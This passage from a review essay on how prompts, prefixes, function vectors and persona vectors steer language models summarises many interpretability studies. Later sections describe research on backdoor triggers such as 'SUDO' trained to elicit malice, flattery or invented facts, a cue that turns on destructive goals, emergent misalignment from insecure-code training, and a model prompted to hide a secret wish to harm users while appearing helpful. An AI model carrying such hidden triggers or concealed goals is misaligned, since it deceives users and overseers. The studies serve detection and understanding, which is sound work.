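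Cheng and Kriegeskorte then replaced the hidden state at one layer with its transformed version and let the model answer. Translation alone moved the answers substantially towards the second question, and the more flexible transformations moved them closer still. They conclude that an affine transformation describes the effect of an instruction well. This fits the way single vectors fail. They can get a model to attend to the right kind of question without fully reorganising its inputs to answer it. The matrix for a state of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, though, so the transformation describes the prompt's effect but is hardly a compact state. The study tested only instructions without demonstrations.

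### What a prefix can do to attention

In most of these tests, the full prompt worked better than the vector. Researchers test the limits of prompts themselves by searching for the best possible prompt and checking whether the model still fails. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefix-tuning, which places freely adjustable vectors before the input at every layer and trains them on examples. Any ordinary prompt placed before the input corresponds to some prefix of the same length, so if no prefix can produce a behaviour, no such prompt can either.

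Suppose that a prefix of one vector takes a share α of a head's attention. If t is the head's output without the prefix and p is the value it reads from the prefix, the new output is

(1 − α)t + αp

This is Xiong and colleagues' formula again, with w = 1 − α and b = αp. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) contains an earlier analysis of this kind. Petrov and colleagues further conclude from it that a prefix can't change which of two input words gets more of a head's attention. If the head gives the words 60% and 30% of its attention, and the prefix takes half, the words get 30% and 15%.

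They tested what this means in practice with small transformers:

- A model with one attention head learned to sort digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.
- A model with four heads learned to sort in either order, add one to each number or add two, with no sign of which task to do. It performed each about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix made it perform the chosen task 90–98% of the time.
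- A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them. With a ten-vector prefix, it sorted the numbers in ascending order and added one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix trained to make it replace each number with how often that number occurred gave only 1%.

The model with four heads is a clear case of selecting a latent behaviour. Choosing one of four tasks takes only two bits, and the weights already contain everything else needed. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers at once and that the prefix causes the next layer to select one.

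The counting failure does not seem to come from the prefix having too few adjustable numbers. Changing a small part of a four-layer model's weights, using exactly as many adjustable numbers as a 12-vector prefix has, gave 92% accuracy on the task, compared with 0% for the prefix.

The formula's restriction on attention holds only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix at a lower layer changes what the higher layers receive, so it can alter their attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in real language models yet still perform badly, and concludes that an inability to change attention isn't the reason. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, so their results may not hold for large models.

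### Prompts that can compute anything

Less than four months later, the same researchers published a result that seems to contradict their first. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that adding a prefix to a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related result, that one fixed transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

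Both conclusions about prefixes can be true. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, explains that the later result uses the head's attention to the prefix and doesn't require any change in attention among the words of the input. With many prefix vectors, different inputs can draw on different ones, so the added part b can vary with the input in almost any way. The prefix then works rather like a table of answers, and greater precision may require a longer prefix.

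The 2023 paper contains a simple example of such a table. If a vocabulary has three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign one output token to each input token. A single prompt token can select at most three of these, whereas a single adjustable vector can select any of the 27 in a transformer built for the purpose. The vector's entries list the three output tokens, and the model looks them up.

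In that case the prompt specifies the behaviour, and the weights supply only a general ability to read it. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them. They therefore disprove the general claim that prompts can't produce new behaviour, but they don't show that a short prompt can do so in an existing language model.

### When an optimal prompt exists

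*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines when a prompt can make a model predict as well as possible on a new target. It starts from the Bayesian account, in which a prompt shifts probability among the tasks in training. If the target is a single task that had nonzero probability in training, a long enough prompt can make an ideal model almost certain of it.

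Coin flips show why length matters. Suppose that a model has learned from coins of every possible bias, all equally common. After n flips with h heads, its best estimate of the probability of heads is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

For a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, a prompt of three tails gives the right estimate, 1/5, but one head after that raises it to 2/6, or 33%. A prompt of 998 flips with 199 heads also gives 20%, and another head barely changes it. A good prompt has to give the model the right degree of confidence as well as the right estimate.

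In the experiments, no sequence of six flips made the trained networks predict this coin optimally, but six freely adjustable vectors did. A network can evidently reach useful internal states that no short sequence of real tokens produces.

Even these vectors failed when the target was an equal mixture of two coins, one landing on heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The networks had been trained on coins of every bias, including these two, but a prompt with as many heads as tails would make an ideal model predict a fair coin rather than either of these. Increasing the number of adjustable vectors from six to 25 didn't help, whereas retraining all the weights did. So even when a model has learned every component of a target, there may be no prompt that makes it assign the right probability to each.

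Genewein and colleagues also expect prompts to fail when a task requires behaviour unlike anything in training. A coin whose exact bias never appeared in training wouldn't count, because the model could still estimate that bias. It is hard to say what would count for large language models, because nobody knows exactly which tasks their training covered.

They also trained adjustable vectors for an untrained transformer with random weights. With six of these vectors, it predicted flips of coins of unknown bias almost optimally, though its performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used to tune the vectors. So bringing out a behaviour with adjustable vectors doesn't by itself show that the model acquired it in training.

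## Do these experiments show what the model itself uses?

When researchers add a vector to a model's activations and the model starts giving antonyms, they have found one way to produce antonyms. A prompt may produce them in another way, so the result is little evidence of what the model itself uses when prompted.

Three inferences are tempting here, and each needs evidence of its own:

- *From decodable to used.* A classifier may be able to read the task from a hidden state that has no effect on the answer. Li and colleagues found many states that identified the task but restored almost nothing when moved to another prompt.
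- *From sufficient to necessary.* An injected vector may be enough to produce a behaviour even if the prompt doesn't depend on anything like it.
- *From right answers to the right rule.* A vector that always makes the model name the next month will look correct if the task is to add one month.

### Vectors that shift months by the wrong amount

A study posted on a forum in 2026 shows how function vectors can pass the usual checks and still carry the wrong rule. The researchers took vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for twelve tasks, each moving a month forward by a fixed number k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, March becomes June. They built the vectors from prompts that each drew on one of six sets of months. All prompts had the same number of examples, so those using smaller sets repeated months more often.

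The vectors passed three checks. The model could do each task from the examples, even for months that the examples left out. Vectors built from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. When the model had no examples, injecting even the vectors from the worst set raised its average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

The researchers then examined the model's wrong answers. For shifts of 2 to 10 months, they calculated a margin by subtracting the share of answers that named a month next to the one in the query from the share of correct answers. A margin of +1 means the vector always performs the task, and −1 means it always produces a neighbouring month.

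| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With vectors from the September–December prompts, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months, whatever the value of k. Average accuracy hid this because a neighbouring month is correct, or nearly so, for shifts of 0, 1 and 11. A model that always got those three shifts right, and only those, would average 3/12, or 25%. The researchers also tried 672 combinations of layer and strength, and none gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

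The model could do the task from the same prompts that produced these vectors, so the vectors must have lost something the prompts provided. One possible reason is that the twelve vectors were so alike. A shared component made up 80–95% of them, and the number of months changed them only slightly.

The researchers blame the low variety of examples, but the four sets with the least variety also consist of consecutive months, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. It also covers only one model and one family of tasks. When the researchers extracted vectors by Hendel and colleagues' method instead, the margin was negative for all six sets.

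### Similar results from different heads

Todd and colleagues chose the heads for a function vector by testing how much each one restored the right answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* does without that causal search. For each head, it calculates

r = (average output on the task's prompts) − (output expected for the same final token in ordinary text)

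and keeps the ten heads with the longest r. The vector to inject can then be the sum of either their average outputs or their deviations r. The table gives Gemma 2 2B's accuracy without examples on 120 test queries per task, for both ways of choosing heads and both ways of building the vector.

| Task | Causal heads, average output | Causal heads, deviation | Deviating heads, average output | Deviating heads, deviation |
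|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two methods shared only two or three of their ten heads but worked about equally well for antonyms, so success with one set of heads doesn't establish that the model relies on that set alone. The two sets may also belong to one mechanism. The deviating heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the causal ones in layers 12 to 15, so the earlier heads could be supplying input to the later ones. In GPT-J, the methods agreed on four to seven heads and performed equally well on every task.

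GPT-2 small had a failure much like the one with months. With the deviation vector for capitals, it named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector determined the kind of answer but didn't include the rule that connects the answer to the query. A test that checked only whether the model named a capital would have counted all 120 answers as correct.

### The size of the push

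If a function vector restores what a working prompt does, it should resemble the change the prompt makes to the hidden state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on past tenses in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. They chose the layers and strengths at which steering worked well, then used 64 new prompts per model, each with a correct version and one with the answers shuffled among the demonstrations.

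For comparison, they copied the last token's state from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer every time, as one would expect, since the last layer's state determines the output. The table shows how much of that effect, measured in log-probability, other changes produced.

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
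|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector that long might change the answer whatever its direction, so the researchers also tried other directions of the same length. In Llama, none of them helped much. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task and two directions taken from correct prompts reached 61–67%, more than the task's own vector. A random direction reached 17%.

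Two differences between the experiments may explain why the one-layer copy failed for Shih and colleagues but restored many tasks for Hendel and colleagues. Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer for the copy, whereas Shih and colleagues used an early layer that suited the added vector, where the task state may not yet have formed. Shih and colleagues also left the shuffled demonstrations in the prompt, where they could still affect later layers. Their result therefore shows that a function vector can work without recreating the natural state at that layer, but it doesn't rule out such a state elsewhere.

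The same researchers give an example in which the model does compute from an edited representation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, and the model writes down the state after each move. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the model uses that representation, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the altered state. This happened 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

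A function vector for the first version produced the intended next state 64% of the time, which looks nearly as good, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) similarly finds that steering methods can closely reproduce a prompt's activations with quite different vectors.

### A stress test for attention heads

Researchers often say that an attention head has a certain role because removing it harms performance, the task can be decoded from its output, and restoring that output recovers performance. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth requirement, that the output should transfer the operation to another prompt. The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The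 full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

Removing the five most important heads in Qwen2.5-7B harmed its performance on clock-time problems about four times as much as on any other kind of problem. For the leading head, restoring its output over the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which on its own would suggest that the head carries addition.

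The control ruled this out, because that answer rose even more, by 1.338, when the output came from a prompt with the same operation as the receiving prompt. Other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones, so the head had carried over something general about the source prompt. None of the tested heads met all four requirements, and the outputs of several had almost no effect in the receiving prompt.

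Such a negative result is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. In a Qwen prompt that left the task open, a known function vector raised success at a comparison task from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had no effect, and success stayed at 0%. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, Quirke could override the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. However, only one of three training runs formed a compact state that made this possible.

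Quirke also looked for a direction that distinguishes addition from subtraction within longer sums, such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily read the operation, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. For one of the two swaps, adding it barely affected the output, so that half of the test provides little evidence.

Hendel and colleagues overrode one task with another, but they replaced the whole hidden state, which erased any competing information in it. Quirke's main tests moved the outputs of one to five heads, while function vectors combine the outputs of ten or more. These tests could have missed a state spread over many heads.

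### An operation that carries over from numbers to letters

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, had one positive result under unusually strict conditions. The experiment used three matching sets of 16 items: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image, with the sets wrapping round at the ends. For each item x in one set, Shan calculated how the hidden state changed with the operation:

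Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

and added this difference to the state for a different item in another set. For example, the difference for the number 3 went into a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If it carried the operation, the model should move from "j" towards "h".

Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, sets and operations in advance, along with the criteria for success, and tested them on two separate groups of prompts. Five combinations passed in the first group and three in the second, but only one, changing "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, passed in both. This isn't a success rate of 1 in 36, because most of the others weren't given the causal test after the model failed to answer the plain questions reliably enough.

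Each measurement compared the real difference with 32 random directions of the same length, a difference for the wrong operation, and four dummy edits that should do nothing. In the successful case, the real difference moved the relative log-probability of the two answers 55% of the way from "next" to "previous". Random directions moved it about 3%, the difference for the wrong operation moved it about 29%, and the dummy edits had no effect. Roughly half of the real difference's effect was therefore specific to the operation.

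A second software package gave the same figures, which checks the code but adds no new data. Shan calculated a separate difference for every item, so the result does not show that a single vector represents "previous". It is still good evidence that part of an operation can carry over from one set of symbols to another.

### The same text as a prompt and as a vector

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and steering more directly in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using the same texts for both in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of opposite texts, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible in a gambling game and one to flip very few. They used the two texts in each pair as system prompts and also derived a steering vector from them, usually the average difference between the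 activations they produced. They then measured the effect of each method on two gambling tasks and two personality questionnaires.

At the standard steering strength, the prompts shifted the models' log-odds a median of 11 times as much as the vectors did, but this ratio depends on the strength. At eight times the standard strength, vectors made from statements such as "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" moved the questionnaire answers six to eight times as much as the prompts did. Vectors made from descriptions of a thrill-seeking person reached only about a fifth of their prompt's effect on the questionnaires and less than a tenth on the gambling tasks, so no single change in strength would make all the vectors match the prompts.

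To compare the pattern of effects instead of their size, the researchers calculated

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|)

where b is the effect on gambling and s is the effect on the questionnaires. Across 28 combinations of text and model, the ranking by this share was similar for prompts and vectors, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.80). Within single models the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.57, and with only seven texts to rank, none of these values was statistically significant. Prompts also shifted the balance towards gambling behaviour in 21 of the 28 cases. The vectors evidently preserve some of what the texts do, but a correlation of this size leaves plenty of room for differences in how they do it.

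Kocielnik and colleagues also checked what the vectors for the task instructions contained. When they removed directions linked to superficial features of the wording, especially mentions of large or small quantities, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained. Much of the apparent preference for risk may therefore have been a preference for bigger numbers.

### Which claims hold up

A convincing test of selection would combine several controls:

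- It uses queries on which the intended rule and its likeliest rivals give different answers, and counts the wrong answers by type.
- It compares the vector with random directions and with vectors for other tasks, all of the same length. The forum study found that thresholds based on random data could be about 150 times too low, compared with thresholds from shuffled real vectors.
- It compares the size of the intervention with the change that the prompt itself makes.
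- It removes the proposed state from a working prompt, and removes something comparable as a control.
- It changes the wording, the labels or the next step, and checks that the answer changes as the rule requires.
- It fixes the layer, the strength and the criteria for success before the final test.

None of the experiments so far applied all of these to one task in one model. The weak claim doesn't need them, since it rests on how little information a short prompt can hold.

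The middle claim is best supported for simple tasks such as antonyms. Hendel and colleagues used task vectors that real prompts had produced, so their results didn't depend on an unnaturally large change to the model's activations. Yin and Steinhardt added evidence that certain attention heads are necessary by removing them and using the removal of random heads as a control.

There is much weaker evidence that an added function vector is a copy of the state the prompt sets, or that a single head holds an operation in a transferable form. The evidence is also weaker when average accuracy is the only measure of a vector's success, because the vector may encode a related rule or just a category of answers.

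The strong claim gains little from these tests, because their prompts, too, described or demonstrated the behaviour.

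## Can a short cue bring out a trait that it does not describe?

Most of the experiments so far had short answers, such as one antonym or one number. People who set up a chatbot usually want it to behave a certain way, such as patiently or bluntly, through a whole conversation. A persona is a consistent set of such dispositions, shown across many responses. Personas test the strong claim better than antonyms do because a persona has several traits at once. A prompt can mention one trait, and researchers can check whether the model also shows another that the prompt leaves out.

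### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by and about many real and fictional characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful assistant, and a chatbot's answers are largely predictions of what that character would write.

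The idea grew out of a view of language models as simulators, which several writers developed from 2022 onwards. They held that a pretrained model can produce a vast range of characters without being any of them. In the persona selection model, post-training then favours one of these characters.

The account also predicts that training a model to give answer y to question x will affect its other behaviour, by making the assistant more like a character who would answer x with y. For example, models trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it can start saying they want to harm people. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, this wider effect disappears, presumably because a helpful character would also write it on request. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled such misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable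 characters in pretraining text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed predictions outside the assistant's answers, which a simple choice of character doesn't explain.

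### How researchers extract persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed a way to find traits in a model's activations. For malice, it works as follows:

1. Write two opposite instructions, one asking for malicious answers and one for harmless answers.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Use another model to discard answers that don't follow their instruction.
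4. Average the hidden states over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract one average from the other.

The persona vector at a given layer is then

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average for the malicious answers and h̄⁻ the average for the harmless ones. Adding v to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

If pretraining supplies the characters, such vectors should exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. Pretrained models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. The first working vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The malice vector's effect levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely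 worked even at the end of pretraining.

The early vectors also steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The traits were evidently available long before post-training, as the persona selection model predicts. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

A persona is also more than a set of particular answers. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop reproducing its own rude answers. With one method, a measure of how much of those answers the model could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but a score for suppression of rudeness in new answers rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Rudeness is therefore a class of responses in the same sense as antonyms.

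These results extend the middle claim to open-ended behaviour, but they don't support the strong claim, because the vectors come from instructions that name the trait. Telling a model to be malicious in a system prompt specifies malice, just as "Give the opposite of this word" specifies antonyms. Measuring a trait that isn't mentioned in the prompt is more informative.

### A rubber duck that discourages friendships

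Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Couplings*, using three invented characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a friendly rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends and rely on Ducky instead.

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents that presented both traits as established facts. The documents were encyclopedia entries, research notes, news articles, question-and-answer pages, plain web text and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed them with about the same number of words of ordinary web text and trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Afterwards, without a special prompt, the model never showed the traits that the researchers planned to measure.

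The researchers then wrote three system prompts for each character, all naming only its other trait. One of Quanquer's was "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing," which mentions neither aliens nor conquest. Under each prompt, they asked the model ten questions ten times each, and another model judged the 100 responses. The questions asked about the model's favourite tree or its ultimate goal, or described a problem with a friend. As a control, they gave the same prompts to a model that had not been trained on the documents.

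| Trait in the prompt | Trait measured | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Names acacia as its favourite tree | 73% | 45% | 51% | 56% | 0% |
| Interested in quantum mechanics | Gives conquest as its goal | 58% | 62% | 21% | 47% | 0% |
| Talks like a rubber duck | Tells the user to give up a friend | 38% | 37% | 59% | 45% | 0% |

These results required both the documents and the prompts, because the prompts had no such effect on the control model and the trained model didn't show these traits without a prompt. Wording still made a large difference. The prompt that gave 21%, "Your strongest interest is in quantum mechanics and quantum computing", means almost the same as the other two.

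The control does not rule out that any prompt with a strong personality would have brought out the second trait in the trained model. A related experiment makes this less likely. The researchers fine-tuned the model further on 1,000 questions and answers that showed a single trait, instead of prompting it. When this was the trait from the documents, such as loving owls, the other trait appeared in 49–93% of responses from Qwen3.5-9B. When it was a similar trait, such as loving eagles or explaining science like Mickey Mouse, the figure was 0–10%. Prompts about eagles would test this more directly.

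Some of the three measured traits are also better tests than others. Naming the acacia is a single fixed answer, much like the favourite animal that changed with a number in an earlier experiment. Telling people to give up their friends is a response class, because the model has to apply the same disposition to different problems.

### From one trait's vector to another trait

Hahm and colleagues also brought out the unmentioned traits by steering. They extracted a persona vector for the first trait from the trained Qwen3.5-9B and added it to the model's activations, with no system prompt. At the best layer and strength, the second trait appeared in six out of ten responses for Acaciawl, nine for Quanquer and seven for Ducky.

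The vectors for the two traits might simply overlap, so that adding one also adds some of the other. To remove any overlap, the researchers calculated

v₁′ = v₁ − [(v₁ · v₂) / ‖v₂‖²] v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for the first and second traits. The result is at right angles to v₂, but adding it still brought out the second trait in seven, eight and six responses out of ten. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, with only ten responses each, so the exact figures mean little. But in the control model, no combination ever produced the second trait. A compact state for one trait can apparently lead to another through computation in later layers.

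Such links can also form chains. The researchers added documents in which a character who discourages friendships recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document connected whisky with rubber ducks, but after further fine-tuning on only the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses. Links don't always work in both directions. Fine-tuning on the friendship trait never brought out the rubber-duck style, though the links for the other two characters worked both ways.

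In these models the strong claim is true, because the prompt doesn't describe the behaviour it brings out. But the researchers had created the connection between the prompt and the behaviour shortly before, by training the models on documents that described it. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl even stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

### Cues whose effect was trained in

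Training can also attach a behaviour to a cue directly. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples in which the question began with a trigger and the answer showed a bad trait, such as malice. In another 500 examples, the same kind of question had no trigger and the answer was ordinary. Some triggers named the trait, such as "persona: evil", but others were rare words or strings such as "SUDO". The answers never referred to the trigger.

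A judge model then rated how strongly each response showed the trait. If p(s) is the probability that the judge gives to a rating s between 0 and 100, the score is

Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

In tests on health questions, this score rose sharply when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal when it was absent. The same happened for flattery and invented facts. "SUDO" doesn't describe any of these traits, although programmers know it as a command for acting with extra permissions. But the model had learned from the 500 examples what to do when the word appeared. Researchers could probably attach almost any behaviour to almost any word this way, so the experiment is weak evidence about which cues work in ordinary models.

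System prompts can become triggers by accident. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under one fixed system prompt and tested them under others. The behaviours included mentioning goblins in every answer. They measured how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its prompt:

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

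Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours were more confined to the training prompt when that prompt's persona vector was further from the model's vector with no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. For instance, after training under "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin behaviour spread to many other contexts.

The researchers then changed this distance by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt much as it would with no system prompt. When they next taught it to flatter users under the playful prompt, the narrowness of the flattery was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first round of training. A prompt therefore seems to work best as a trigger when it puts the model in an unusual state.

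Activation patching supports this explanation. Restoring the original model's activations at the system prompt tokens weakened narrow behaviours most. Broad behaviours depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every context.

### Cues that also rely on pretraining

In one experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use outdated names for birds. The models then behaved as if they were in the 19th century on other subjects too, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. The persona selection model easily explains this, since someone who uses such names probably lived at that time. However, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the team found the broad effect in GPT-4.1, a much weaker one in an open-weight model, and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

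Another of the team's experiments used a short cue in the prompt, whereas the bird names were training data. The team fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took on the destructive goals of the first film's Terminator. The fine-tuning had taught neither the cue nor the behaviour, so the model must have connected them through what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

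This is better evidence for the strong claim than the trigger words are, because "1984" doesn't describe a wish to destroy anything. But the model first needed fine-tuning to take on the role, and a person who knew the films could have guessed the result.

The evidence from models without special fine-tuning is weaker. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal in stories about dangerous AI. The cue doesn't mention paperclips, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal. However, the cue implies that the model has a secret goal, and this is only one example.

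Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for less visible effects. Olmo 3 7B answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. One system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully, because this was not an opportunity. Amram removed any noticeably suspicious answers, then used the pretrained version of the model to calculate

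Λ = Σ [ log P(answer | harm header) − log P(answer | neutral header) ]

over 30 answers. The harm header described an assistant with the secret desire, and the neutral header described an ordinary one. A higher total suggests that the answers came from the model with the secret desire.

When a set of answers from that model was compared with a set from a model without the prompt, the first set had the higher total 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4.1 and the chat version of Olmo did no better than chance when asked directly which prompt had produced an answer. So the prompt affected ordinary answers in ways it didn't describe, and the pretrained model could detect the difference. But the effect was only statistical, and when the model had an opportunity to cause harm, its answers were harmful no more often than without the prompt.

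None of these experiments shows a short cue bringing out a trait it does not mention across open-ended conversation in a model without special fine-tuning. Such a test is hard to design. If the cue and the trait usually appear together in ordinary text, a reader can infer the trait from the cue, so the cue partly describes it. If they don't, as with rubber ducks and hostility to friendship, researchers have to create the connection themselves.

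### Prompts and steering as changes in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a single explanation for why prompts and vectors can have similar effects. As in Xie and colleagues' account, examples in the prompt strengthen the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as a persona. Steering changes how probable the concept was to begin with. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up:

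log-odds of the persona = starting log-odds + effect of steering + evidence from the prompt

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a rude persona start at 1 to 1,000, and that each rude example in the prompt multiplies them by 4. After three examples the odds are 64 to 1,000, or a probability of 6%. After five the probability is 51%, and after seven it is 94%. The first few examples seem to have almost no effect, and then two more can change the model's behaviour sharply. Steering that multiplies the odds by 16 would bring this change two examples sooner.

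The researchers report that a model of this kind predicts the behaviour of language models well, including sudden changes when combining examples with steering. This result resembles the finding that small transformers mix task vectors according to the probability of each task.

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view of fine-tuning, in which training examples are evidence about the assistant's character. They consider the strict version of this view too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some features that pretrained models lack. A single belief may also be too simple an explanation of prompting and steering. In the risk-taking experiments, the same texts had similar but far from identical patterns of effects when used as prompts and as steering vectors.

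### Are personas stable states?

All this assumes that a persona is something definite that a model can enter. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) argues that if characters shade into one another without boundaries, any division into personas is arbitrary. For personas to be definite, there should be stable regions of activation space that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving.

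In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a librarian, a ghost and a demon. They averaged the hidden states for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction separated the usual assistant from more fantastical roles.

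A small number of directions makes roles easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the roles have boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three stable regions: the assistant, a malicious persona and a persona that claims to be conscious. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant's region.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on what sustains a persona, using a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to claim consciousness. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then left the text unchanged but moved the stored activations for the model's earlier answers towards the assistant persona, and the model called itself a language model in all ten replies. The persona evidently depended on an internal state carried over from earlier answers, though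 they describe the result as preliminary.

They also distinguish personas from roles. Prompting a model to play Charles Darwin, for example, largely leaves its internal representation of true and false statements intact, while fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious changes it much more. A short prompt may therefore produce only a shallow role, even if the answers are convincing.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

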